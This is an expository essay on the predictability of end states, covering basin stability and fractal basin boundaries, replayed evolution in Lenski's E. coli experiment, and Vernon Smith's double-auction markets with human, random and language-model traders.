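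Flint says that a system "dies" when something pushes it out of its basin. The edge of the basin can be far away in one direction and very close in another. For example, a robot that moves a vase may cope with almost anything that happens to the vase, but tiny changes to the robot's memory could disable it or give it a different destination.

It is easy to think a basin is larger than it is. Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess x and repeatedly replacing it with

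x − 0.004x(x² − 2).

The essay treats every number that the computer can store as part of the basin, so that someone could overwrite the guess at any time and still get the right answer. That isn't true of this program:

| Guess | Where the program ends up |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.414 |
| 22 | 1.414 |
| 20 | −1.414 |
| −1 | −1.414 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 25 | Swings further away at every step |

The program has a second attractor at −1.414, because the square of that number is also two. It also fails completely for large guesses. Someone who tried only guesses between 1 and 10 would have got the same answer every time.

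### The size of a basin

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed measuring a basin by running the system from many random starting points and calculating the share of runs that reach the target. They call this share basin stability. With 500 runs, its standard error is at most about 2.2 percentage points, however many variables the system has.

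The usual test of stability is to disturb a system slightly and see how fast it recovers. Menck and colleagues show with a simple model of the Amazon why this can mislead. Trees draw up water and return it to the air, which brings more rain, so a fairly dry region can support a forest as long as enough of it is already forest. Let C be the share of the land with tree cover. Above a threshold, the cover changes at the rate

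rC(1 − C) − xC,

where r is the rate of growth and x is the death rate. Below the threshold there is no growth, and the trees die out. With r = 1 and x = 0.2, a surviving forest settles at 80% cover.

A drier climate raises the threshold. When the threshold is 30%, all starting points from 30% to 100% cover lead to forest, so the forest's basin stability is 70%. When the threshold is 70%, basin stability is only 30%. But the forest recovers from a very small loss equally fast in both cases, so testing it with small disturbances would not reveal this decline. With a threshold of 70%, a forest at 80% cover would die out after losing slightly more than an eighth of its trees.

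That last number measures something different from the size of the basin. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) defines the stability threshold as the smallest disturbance that can push a system out of its basin, which is the distance from the attractor to the nearest point on the rim. Even a huge basin can have a rim close to the attractor on one side.

Basin stability also depends on which starting points the researcher samples. Logging and drought make some levels of tree cover more likely than others, and Menck and colleagues suggest weighting the starting points by how likely the disturbances are. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020) applies the same counting method to interacting climate tipping elements, which are parts of the climate that can shift to a different state. There, too, the result measures how often the modelled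 climate returns after the disturbances the researchers chose to include.

### A pendulum over three magnets

A marble in a smooth bowl will end up at the bottom wherever it starts. Suppose instead that an iron bob hangs from a long rod above three identical magnets at the corners of a triangle. If someone pulls the bob to one side and lets go, friction will eventually stop it, almost certainly next to one of the magnets, but it is often very hard to predict which one.

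*Variations on chaos in physics* (2016) describes a map of this pendulum in which each starting point has the colour of the magnet where the bob stops. Each magnet has a patch of solid colour around it. Elsewhere the three colours are mixed, and enlarging the map shows more mixing at smaller scales. Because the magnets are identical, a third of the starting points in any region placed symmetrically around them should lead to each one. Each magnet's basin stability is therefore about 33%, but this figure doesn't help predict where the bob will stop from a particular starting point in the mixed areas.

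In *Doubly Transient Chaos*, Motter, Gruiz and colleagues (2013) simulated pairs of pendulum bobs that started almost together but ended at different magnets. While the two bobs were separating, the distance between them doubled roughly four times in the time a bob's energy took to halve. Tiny differences also grow among the molecules in a gas, but with the pendulum they can change the outcome.

### How much better measurement helps

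Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) worked out how this limits prediction, a problem known as final-state sensitivity. Wagemakers (2025), in *The Basins Zoo*, explains their method. Suppose we can measure a starting point only to within an error ε. If every point within that distance leads to the same attractor, we know the outcome. Otherwise the starting point is uncertain. The uncertain share f of all starting points typically follows the rule

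f(ε) ∝ ε^α, with α = D − d,

where D is the number of dimensions in the space of starting points and d is the dimension of the boundary between the basins.

If the boundary is a smooth line on a two-dimensional map, α = 2 − 1 = 1. The uncertain points form a strip along the line, and halving the error halves the strip's width. But some boundaries are fractal, meaning they keep showing new detail at smaller scales, and can have a dimension between one and two. In general, halving the uncertain share requires measurements 2^(1/α) times as precise.

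| Boundary | α | Improvement in measurement needed to halve the uncertain share |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 | 2 times |
| Newton's method for the three cube roots of 1 | 0.57 | 3.4 times |
| A mathematical example from the 1983 paper | 0.2 | 32 times |
| An imaginary system | 0.1 | 1,024 times |
| The three-magnet pendulum | about 0.05 | about a million times |

(Newton's method solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess, and the first guess decides which solution it finds.)

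Suppose that measuring the imaginary system's starting point to the nearest millimetre leaves the end state uncertain for 40% of starting points. Reducing that to 20% would require measuring to about a thousandth of a millimetre, and 10% would require about a millionth. For 5%, the error would have to be much smaller than an atom.

The last row comes from *Basin Adjacency Graphs* (Wagemakers, Srivastava and Sanjuán, 2026), which represents a map of basins as a network with one node for each connected patch of colour. For the pendulum, doubling the resolution of the map multiplied the number of patches by about 3.6. The pendulum's basin boundary had a measured dimension of 1.95 on grids of up to 500 by 500 points. The figure of a million is rough, because a dimension of 1.93 would reduce it to about 20,000.

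The rule may also fail at scales much finer than those grids. Motter and colleagues found that the pendulum's boundary looks fractal across a wide range of scales but thins out at extremely small ones, where α approaches 1. This happens because friction slows the bob and nothing keeps it moving. In principle, better measurements would eventually improve predictions at the normal rate, but only once they were far more precise than anyone is likely to make them with a tabletop pendulum.

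Systems like this don't seem to be rare. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) argued that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems. *Ubiquity of Uncertainty in Neuron Systems* (2025) reports them in all five neuron models it examines, each set up to have several attractors. Wagemakers and colleagues mapped one vibrating system on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, and about 96% of the points had a neighbour that ended at a different attractor. But changing the conditions can remove the problem. Wagemakers notes that a pendulum driven by a regular push can have several final motions when friction is low, but only one when friction is increased.

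### Mixed basins and coarser outcomes

*Basin entropy* (Daza, Wagemakers and colleagues, 2016) proposes a single number for how hard it is to predict where a system will end up. The researchers divide the space of starting points into small boxes and follow 25 starting points from each. They then calculate the entropy of the end states within each box and average it over all the boxes. The result is zero if the system has only one end state. If three end states are equally mixed in every box, it is 1.58 bits, the same as for a fair three-way draw.

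Four systems with two attractors each illustrate the measure. In every system, half of the starting points lead to each attractor, so basin stability is 50% for all four, but basin entropy is different for each. Two of the systems have smooth basin boundaries. The other two have riddled basins, where α is zero and measuring the starting point more precisely doesn't help predict the outcome.

Basin entropy also shows how much easier a forecast becomes when the question is less detailed. *Unpredictability and basin entropy* (Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2022) uses a model of motion in a galaxy that a star can leave by three exits. Counting two of the exits as one lowered the basin entropy, even though the boundary was exactly as fractal as before. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts only that the pendulum will stop at *some* magnet doesn't have to work out which one. Having several attractors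 is a problem only if they differ in the feature being forecast.

Nobody can map the basins of a realistic climate model like this, because it has too many variables and each run takes a lot of computation. In *Alternate states and intermingledness in complex high-dimensional systems*, Datseris, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) instead sort existing runs by end state, such as a strong or a collapsed Atlantic circulation. For each measured quantity, they divide the average distance between runs in the same group by the average distance between runs in different groups. A ratio near one means that the groups overlap and the quantity does little to distinguish the end states. The method can therefore suggest what to monitor, but it can't reveal an end state that none of the runs reached.

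### What a forecaster has to know

To predict an end state without following the path, a forecaster has to know that there is only one attractor, or that all the attractors share the predicted feature. Trying many starting points helps but can't prove either. If a second attractor has a basin covering 1% of the starting points, 500 random runs have less than a 1% chance of missing it. If the basin covers only 0.1%, the chance of missing it is about 61%. A physical argument can sometimes rule out other attractors. Friction and the shape of the bowl, for example, leave the marble only one place to stop.

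The basin must also be wide enough to include the actual starting point, despite any error in measuring it. Later disturbances must be small enough for the system to correct. For the heated room, this means checking how often the outside temperature falls below freezing, because the heater can keep an empty room at 20 °C in any warmer weather.

An opponent makes that last condition much harder to check. A wide basin gives good protection against random disturbances, because they push the system in all directions. An opponent will look for the place where the edge of the basin is closest, so the stability threshold matters more than the basin's size. A chess player could be safe against almost every reply chosen at random and still lose because the opponent finds a reply that wins.

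## Twelve populations of bacteria and the repeatability of evolution

Biologists can test on a small scale whether evolution would repeat itself by starting several populations from the same ancestor. In 1988, Richard Lenski used a single strain of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, to start twelve populations in separate flasks of the same sugary liquid. Each day, researchers move a hundredth of each flask's contents into fresh liquid, where the bacteria double about 6.6 times to restore their numbers. This adds up to roughly 2,400 generations a year. Every 500 generations, researchers freeze samples. The frozen cells survive, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and grow it alongside its descendants.

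Lenski's laboratory ran the experiment for 75,000 generations before Jeffrey Barrick's took it over in 2022. The populations passed 80,000 generations in August 2024. All twelve started out identical, apart from a harmless genetic marker, and have been kept in the same conditions. The differences between them therefore come from chance, mainly in which mutations arose and which of those died out while still rare.

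### A predictable rise in fitness

To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with a competitor and compare how fast each grows. A fitness of 1.5 relative to the ancestor means that the evolved bacteria grow 50% faster while the two share the same food. Fitness rose in all twelve populations, quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves that describe this rise, where w is average fitness and t is the number of generations:

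w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431) (a hyperbola)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095 (a power law)

The hyperbola levels off at about 1.70. The power law also slows down but has no upper limit. It gives a fitness of 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.66 after 40,000 and 2.25 after a million. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the hyperbola consistently underestimated it.

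*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then tested the curves on 10,000 further generations, using more than 1,100 new competitions. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law a gain of 3.9%. The populations gained 5.1% on average, so even the power law's prediction was slightly too low.

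The forecast was good, even though the curve alone doesn't show what causes its shape. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that several different models produce the same kind of slowing rise, including models in which mutations don't directly affect one another's benefits. This is a reason to be careful about extending the curve to a million generations. With melting ice, by contrast, we know why the forecast works and can say what would make it fail.

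The populations also differed somewhat around this average. At 60,000 generations, the standard deviation of their fitness was about 5%, slightly more than at 40,000. The three fittest populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than those of the others. Another population, Ara+1, was at least 4% less fit than any other and improved the least, although it had the most room for improvement. Lenski and colleagues suggest that its earlier mutations had left it with fewer or smaller improvements available. These differences are small compared with the total gain of about 70%, but the populations were not converging on a single level of fitness.

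These figures come from only nine of the twelve populations, because the standard test no longer works on the other three. Two no longer form colonies that researchers can count reliably, and the third has begun to eat another food.

### The population that used citrate

The liquid contains glucose, the sugar that the bacteria normally eat, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. According to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018), the high citrate level is a historical accident. A 1950 recipe included a lot of citrate because citrate helped penicillin kill bacteria in a particular laboratory technique, and later laboratories kept the recipe for other purposes. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and for about 31,000 generations none of the twelve populations did.

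National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* describes how citrate users spread in one of the populations. They made up 0.5% of it at generation 31,500 and 19% within another thousand generations, but had nearly vanished by generation 33,000. They then took over in about 120 generations, and with the extra food the population grew to several times its former size.

One possible explanation was an extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time. Another was a more ordinary mutation that could work only after certain earlier ones. In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by thawing bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, according to the abstract quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution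 of E. coli* (2008). Only 17 of more than 3,000 replays produced any, and none of those 17 started with bacteria from before generation 20,000. The population's earlier history had made the change more likely, which is an example of path dependence, where the end state depends on early, often accidental, events.

The first step towards using citrate was a duplication that put a copy of a citrate transporter gene next to a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present. Leon and colleagues engineered an equivalent change into bacteria from different times. It increased fitness by about 1% in the original ancestor, which is barely measurable, and by about 2% in the strain where it had arisen naturally. But it reduced fitness in 11 of 23 other strains from the same population, by more than 20% in five of them.

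They concluded that the change faced two obstacles. Early in the experiment, bacteria with a 1% advantage would have lost to others with bigger improvements in using glucose. Later, some lineages acquired mutations that made the change harmful. The change could therefore succeed only in a lineage where it was still (or again) helpful, and only after competition had slowed enough for its carriers to survive until further mutations made them much better at using citrate.

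Citrate use evolves easily under other conditions. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* with citrate as almost the only food and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. In Lenski's flasks, no second population had evolved the ability after another 20 years, as Minnich and Hovde (2025) note in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. Both results fit Leon and colleagues' explanation, because bacteria gain far more from using citrate when there is little glucose to compete for.

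The failure of the other eleven populations is weak evidence of path dependence. One success in twelve populations over 31,500 generations suggests a rate of about one per 378,000 generations of a single population. If that rate were constant and the same in every flask, there would still be a 24% chance that none of the other eleven would succeed between generations 31,500 and 80,000. The replays are much better evidence because they show that the chance of success depended on which point in the population's history the bacteria came from.

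### Mutations, genes and functions

The twelve populations are much less alike in their DNA than in their fitness. Lenski and colleagues report that very few mutations are identical across populations, even in genes that acquired beneficial mutations in most or all of them. Properly comparing repeatability at different levels requires far more than twelve populations.

In *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence*, Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues (2012) grew 115 lines of bacteria from a common ancestor for 2,000 generations at 42.2 °C, the highest temperature at which the bacteria could persist in the experiment. Fitness rose in every line, by 42% on average. They then sequenced one genome from each line, excluded one line with an unusually high mutation rate, and measured how much each pair of the remaining 114 had in common.

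| What the researchers compared | Average share that two lines had in common |
|---|---|
| Exact mutations | 2.6% |
| Genes with mutations | 20.2% |
| Operons (groups of genes that the cell switches on together) | 24.5% |
| Functional units (groups of genes that work together) | 31.5% |

Grouping mutations into larger categories should increase the overlap between lines somewhat. But each line had only about 11 mutations, and if they had fallen at random among the bacterium's roughly 4,000 genes, two lines would have shared well under 1% of their mutated genes. One gene, *ybaL*, had mutations in 65 lines. Many of those mutations disabled it in different ways, and once a gene is disabled, further damage brings little benefit. Tenaillon and colleagues estimate that at least 850 sites in the genome could have had beneficial mutations of the kind they saw.

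Even at the level of functional units, two lines shared less than a third of their changes. A prediction that another line would alter the same functions as the last one would usually be wrong about most of them.

A forecast that combined two of the targets would have been more reliable. All 114 lines had a mutation either in the *rpoBC* genes, which encode parts of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, or in *rho*, whose protein helps to stop the copying. Lines with one kind of mutation tended not to have the other, and the two groups also differed in their other mutations, but their average fitness was the same. A forecaster who had seen the first hundred lines could therefore have been confident that the next would have a mutation in one place or the other, without knowing which. Similarly, the star's exit from the model galaxy is easier to predict when the forecaster counts two of the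 exits as one.

### Why traits are more predictable than genes

Nourmohammad, Held and Lässig (2013), in *Universality and predictability in molecular quantitative genetics*, explain why evolution so often has this pattern. They consider a trait, such as how strongly a gene is expressed, whose value E is the sum of small contributions from many places in the genome. Fitness is highest at some optimal value E* and falls on either side:

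f = f* − c(E − E*)²

Here f* is the highest possible fitness and c sets how strongly selection punishes a departure from the optimum.

Suppose that 20 sites in the genome can each be on or off, and a trait's value is the number that are on. If the optimum is 10, 184,756 combinations produce it. When a mutation turns off one of the ten active sites, turning on any of the eleven inactive ones restores the trait. Selection acts on the total and favors none of these repairs over the others, so populations can keep the same trait while their genes diverge.

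If the optimum is 20 instead, only one combination produces it, so predicting the trait also predicts the genes. Traits are easier to predict than genes because many combinations of genes give nearly the same trait, and this difference in predictability should be greater for traits that depend on many sites.

Nourmohammad and colleagues measure the predictability of a trait by comparing two kinds of variation:

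P = √(variation within one population / mean squared distance between two populations)

If two populations differ no more than members of one population usually do, P is of order one, and we can predict a lot about one population from the other. Without selection on the trait, P falls to a small value as the populations drift apart. Selection towards a shared optimum can keep P high for a very long time, even if the optimum moves. But if the optimum moves differently for each population, the trait becomes less predictable. All of Lenski's populations live in the same kind of liquid, and separate species in the wild rarely have conditions so alike.

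### When few paths are open

Sometimes most of the possible paths to an outcome are closed. In 2006, Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations in a bacterial enzyme that together increase resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold. The five mutations could arise one at a time in 120 different orders. The researchers made every combination of the mutations and measured its resistance. They counted a path as open only if resistance rose at every step (Venkataram, Sellis and Petrov, *Ploidy and the Predictability of Evolution in Fisher's Geometric Model*, 2013), and found that only 18 of the 120 paths were open.

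The other routes were closed because of epistasis, which means that the effect of a mutation can depend on which mutations are already present. *Statistical Physics of Evolutionary Trajectories on Fitness Landscapes* (Manhart and Morozov, 2013) gives a simple example with two sites, each of which can change from A to B, where BB is the fittest combination. If both single changes are improvements, evolution can go from AA to BB by either route. If changing the second site first is harmful, only the route that starts with the first site is open. If both single changes are harmful, a population that can only move to fitter combinations is stuck at AA.

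Knowing that only 18 paths are open reduces the uncertainty about the order from 6.9 bits to at most 4.2, which still leaves several plausible paths. Lobkovsky, Wolf and Koonin (2011), in *Predictability of evolutionary trajectories in fitness landscapes*, point out that even a few open paths can differ greatly from one another, in which case we would often be badly wrong about the intermediate steps. They therefore measure how far apart the likely paths are, instead of just counting them.

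This kind of prediction also starts from a known outcome. Weinreich and colleagues knew which five mutations the resistant enzyme had, and asked in which order they could have arisen. Venkataram and colleagues call this backward predictability. Forward predictability is the chance that a population starting again would evolve the same way, perhaps with entirely different mutations. In their simulations, backward and forward predictability were inversely related.

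Other sets of mutations allow more paths. Venkataram and colleagues describe a similar study of five beneficial mutations from evolved bacteria, in which most orders were possible. In another system, between zero and nine of the 24 orders for four mutations were possible, depending on which four the researchers picked.

Epistasis, the interaction between mutations, can make evolution's path easier to predict but its endpoint harder to predict. On a perfectly smooth landscape, with one peak and no epistasis, every sequence of improvements leads to the same place. Lobkovsky and colleagues note that the path is then as ambiguous as it can be, because the improvements can come in any order. Interactions close some of the paths, but they can also create several peaks. The system then has more than one attractor, like the pendulum over three magnets, and a population's early mutations may decide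 which peak it reaches.

### Gould and Conway Morris

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known argument that evolution is unpredictable. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it run again. Any replay, he wrote, would send evolution "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories during a two-step evolution experiment with bacteria*). Each event depends on those before it, so changing an early one changes everything after it. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* connects this claim to epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on others. If each mutation's benefit were independent of the others, later mutations would not depend on earlier ones,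 and history would have little influence.

Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, argues the opposite in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*. His evidence is convergent evolution, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. For example, bacteria and archaea, a separate group of single-celled organisms, each evolved a rotating motor for swimming, and both include species adapted to extreme heat or salt. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes. On this view, a replay would differ in its details, but similar traits would evolve again.

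Conway Morris and Gould disagree partly about what counts as the same outcome. A replay that produced no humans but some other intelligent, tool-using animal would fit Conway Morris's forecast and could still be radically different in Gould's sense. Lenski's experiment supports both of them, because the rise in fitness was repeatable but the use of citrate depended on history.

In a 2018 review, Blount, Lenski and the biologist Jonathan Losos concluded that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, but that different outcomes become more likely as their separate histories get longer. The *Anolis* lizards that Losos studies are a well-known example of this repeatability. On each of the large Caribbean islands, they evolved into several of the same types, such as short-legged ones that live on twigs and long-legged ones that live near the ground. They began with similar bodies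 and genes and found similar trees to live in. But Venkataram and colleagues note that field studies of this kind mostly test whether the end state is predictable and reveal little about the path.

Experiments with microbes also show the effect of ancestry. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress is Contingent on Genetic Background* reports that both the traits and the genes involved in adapting to heat depend on the strain's existing genome. The 115 heat-adapted lines therefore agreed partly because they started with identical genomes. But *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports an experiment in which history affected the viruses' genes and not their traits.

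Newer field studies have tested forecasts as well as looked for patterns afterwards. In 1992, researchers in Sweden moved marine snails from a shore with many crabs to a small rock exposed to waves. Diego Garcia Castillo and colleagues used the differences between existing crab-shore and wave-shore snails to predict how the transplanted population would change. They reported in 2024 that its shells and genes had changed over 30 years much as predicted. They knew the conditions the snails faced and had seen what evolution produced in those conditions nearby.

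Another 2024 study, of stick insects, helps to explain why some forecasts can succeed while others fail. Patrik Nosil and colleagues followed ten populations for at least a decade each and found that striped insects became more and less common in the same predictable way. These changes involved variants that the populations already had. The origin of new colour forms was less predictable, because it depended on which mutations happened to arise.

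Population size affects how much chance matters. In large populations, the most useful single mutations arise repeatedly, so different populations are more likely to acquire the same ones. In a small population, the mutation that spreads may be whichever useful one happens to arise first. But Nourmohammad and colleagues explain that a very large population can also produce rare double mutations, which make possible additional evolutionary paths that it could not follow one mutation at a time. In some models, predictability is therefore highest at intermediate population sizes.

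Conway Morris's prediction is thus more plausible when close relatives face the same pressures and only a few kinds of change will help. Large populations usually make repetition more likely too, because they depend less on a lucky mutation. Gould's prediction is more plausible for distant relatives, or for a trait that requires an unusual sequence of mutations.

### What lists of convergence leave out

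Long lists of convergent traits are weaker evidence of repeatability than they look, because people notice matches and rarely record the lineages in which nothing similar happened. For example, kangaroos graze much as many deer and antelopes do, but they look and move quite differently. To estimate how repeatable a trait is, we need to know how many lineages could have evolved it. We know that number for Lenski's experiment, but usually not for the history of life. Lists of inventions made more than once have the same problem.

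Suppose a trait has a 1% chance of evolving in any one lineage, and a thousand lineages have the opportunity. It will evolve independently about ten times, which would look impressive on a list of convergences. The list would support a forecast that the trait will evolve somewhere, but a prediction that it will evolve in a particular lineage would be wrong 99% of the time.

Some matches are also less independent than they seem. The eyes of flies and mice have very different structures, but versions of the same gene, *Pax6*, help control the development of both. Their common ancestor already had that gene, which may have made eyes more likely to evolve in both lineages. Rerunning evolution without that ancestor would be a much harder test of whether eyes would evolve again.

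Lists of unique traits are biased in the other direction. In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 innovations that supposedly evolved only once with 55 that evolved repeatedly, and found that the unique ones were generally much older. Early evolution may have been less repeatable, but some of those innovations may have evolved more than once in lineages that died out and left no trace.

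## Auction experiments in which prices settle whoever trades

Lenski gave identical bacteria the same food every day to see how much chance would matter. Starting in 1955, the economist Vernon Smith similarly kept the conditions of trade in experimental markets the same from one period to the next. Smith calculated a price in advance without telling the traders, who were students, and they usually reached it within a few periods of five to ten minutes each.

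Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962) describes ten of these markets. Each buyer received a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller received a card showing the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Anyone could raise a hand and shout a price, and anyone on the other side could accept it. The two then had a binding contract and dropped out until the next period, when everyone started again with the same cards. Economists call this a double auction because both buyers and sellers name prices. Most large stock exchanges use a version of it.

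### Four buyers and four sellers

Here is a small market of the same kind:

| Buyer | Most they will pay | Seller | Least they will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $10 | Ed | $2 |
| Ben | $8 | Fay | $4 |
| Cat | $6 | Gus | $5 |
| Dan | $4 | Hal | $9 |

At a price of $4.50, three buyers want the good but only Ed and Fay will sell, so the buyer left out has a reason to bid more. At $6.50, three sellers are willing but only Ann and Ben will buy, so the seller left out has a reason to ask for less. Between $5 and $6, three people on each side want to trade. This is where supply and demand cross, and economists call it the competitive equilibrium. The forecast is therefore three trades, each priced between $5 and $6, with Dan and Hal left out. The three buyers who trade value the goods at a total of $24 and the three sellers' costs total $11, so the total gain is $13.

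Ann could instead buy from Hal, Ben from Gus, Cat from Fay and Dan from Ed. Nobody would lose money, but the total gain would be only $8, or 62% of what was available.

In Smith's first market, 11 buyers and 11 sellers had cards with price limits from $0.75 to $3.25, and the predicted price was $2.00. The average prices in the five trading periods were $1.80, $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03. The typical distance of individual prices from $2.00 fell from 11.8% to 3.5%. Eight of Smith's ten markets tended strongly toward the predicted price, although it would have been very hard to guess who would trade with whom, or in what order.

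Teachers in many countries have since repeated the experiment through an online platform, as part of about 2,000 classroom experiments on trade and bargaining. Across some 9,000 trading periods, prices started about 15% above equilibrium on average and converged to within 2% of it. Students captured an average of 81.5% of the possible gains, and the number of trades was close to the forecast. Most students were not trading for money, and most classes played only one or two periods.

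### Traders who bid at random

In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls discovering by accident that the students could have reached the equilibrium by doing much less than trying to make a profit. In a course on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon, he had a class trade by hand and then write programs to trade for them. The class asked him for a program to compete against, so he and Dan Gode wrote one with a single line of code. It bid a random price between zero and the good's value to it when buying, and asked for a random price between its cost and $200 when selling.

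Twelve copies of this program captured about 99% of the possible gains, almost the same share as the students. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain this result. They found and fixed many bugs, but the result did not change.

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) studied an auction in which the traders were programs that had no memory or strategy and could not learn. The only limit on the programs was that they couldn't trade at a loss. Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure.

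The small market shows how this limit helps. Without it, everyone would eventually trade with someone, and the total gain would always be $8, which is all the values minus all the costs. With the limit, Dan can't pay more than $4 and Hal can't accept less than $9, so both have trouble finding a partner. A random bid from Ann is also higher than a random bid from Dan 80% of the time. The total gain can now range from $8 to $13, depending on who trades with whom.

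Random bidding can also waste only so much, because the mistakes are either rare or cheap. Suppose there is one item for sale, a keen buyer who values it at 1, and a huge crowd of buyers who each value it at some smaller amount β. Everyone makes one random bid, and the highest wins. With so many bidders, someone in the crowd will bid almost exactly β. The keen buyer bids more than that with probability 1 − β, so the expected gain is

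(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β².

This reaches its minimum of 0.75 when β is 0.5. When β is 0.1 the crowd rarely wins, and when β is 0.9 it usually wins but little is lost. Sunder gives the same 75% minimum for an auction where bids are binding and the highest wins, compared with almost zero for handing out the item at random. Letting sellers name prices too raises the minimum to 81%.

### What random traders get wrong

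The equilibrium forecast covers prices as well as gains from trade, and random traders match it less closely on prices. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other. The size of the error can be calculated in advance from the probabilities.

Smith's fourth market shows why. All the sellers had the same card, $3.10, which was also the predicted price. Random sellers would never ask for less than $3.10 and would usually ask for more, so their average price would be too high. Prices among Smith's students also stayed too high, at about 20 cents above the forecast. But when Smith repeated the experiment with real money, including a small payment for making a trade, every trade in the third period was at exactly $3.10. Random traders could not have adjusted like this.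 Cliff and Bruten gave their programs a simple form of learning, which brought the results significantly closer to those of people.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that random traders' prices don't settle. The standard deviation of prices in a typical period was 8.53 for random traders, compared with 1.70 for people and 1.74 for programs that learned from earlier bids and trades. They ask whether anyone would say the price of wheat had converged if it jumped between $371 and $736 all day, every day.

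They also dispute that the ban on losses is a rule of the market. The organisers of an auction don't know what the good is worth to each buyer, so only the buyers can keep themselves from paying too much. This seems right, and Sunder's later account explicitly assumes that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses". The experiment therefore shows that traders need some skill, though very little, to capture most of the gains.

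| Forecast | Random traders who refuse losses | People |
|---|---|---|
| Traders capture most of the possible gains | Yes | Usually |
| The average price is close to equilibrium | Only for some shapes of supply and demand | Usually |
| Individual prices settle down | No | Usually, after several periods |

The classroom markets partly support both sides. Within a period, a rise in price tended to be followed by a fall, about as strongly as with random bidding. But the range of students' prices narrowed from one period to the next, while in simulations with random traders it stayed the same.

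Random orders can even predict some features of a real stock exchange. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, used about six million events from 11 stocks on the London Stock Exchange. In their model, impatient traders buy or sell immediately at the best price on offer, while patient traders name a price and wait. All of them act at random. The model predicts the average spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices:

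spread = (μ/α) × (0.28 + 1.86 ε^(3/4)).

Here μ is the rate of impatient orders, α is how densely patient orders arrive at each price, and ε compares the number of waiting orders that traders cancel with the number they fill. After measuring these quantities for each stock, Farmer and colleagues could explain 96% of the variation in spreads between stocks and 76% of the variation in how fast prices wander. But their model doesn't predict whether a share will go up or down, and they accept that intelligent traders are essential for determining the level of prices.

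### Language models as traders

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's first market with three language models, which newer ones have since replaced. They gave the models the same cards and told them to maximise profit. Each market had five rounds, and the researchers ran it ten times per model. These are the results for the fifth round:

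| Traders | Trades (forecast: 6) | Average price (forecast: $2.00) | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

Struski and colleagues conclude that language models converge less well than people. But Smith's students, who traded in a single session, are a demanding comparison. In the later classroom markets, which used different cards, prices were typically about 28% away from equilibrium. GPT-5.4 mini's prices were closer to equilibrium than that, and it captured a larger share of the gains from trade than the average class.

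The larger models' failure to trade is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.4 often improved its offers by one cent at a time and still hadn't closed the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices when the round ended after 300 turns. A random bidder doesn't hold out for a better deal, so it eventually names a price that someone accepts. The forecast therefore also requires traders who are willing to settle before time runs out, and a more capable model is not necessarily better at this.

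### Goods that traders can resell

Buyers in Smith's 1962 experiments could not resell what they bought, so the good was worth only the amount on the buyer's card. In 1988, Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported experiments in which traders could hold an asset and sell it later. The asset paid a dividend after each of 15 or 30 periods, and everyone knew the chances of each possible dividend. If 15 dividends average 24 cents each, the asset is worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents just before the last payment.

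The experiments still used a double auction, but in 14 of the 22 the price rose well above the value of the asset's dividends and then crashed. Bubbles were less common with experienced traders but still occurred. A buyer who pays $5 for an asset worth $3 in dividends can profit if someone else will pay $6, so traders' refusal to trade at an expected loss no longer keeps the price near the asset's value.

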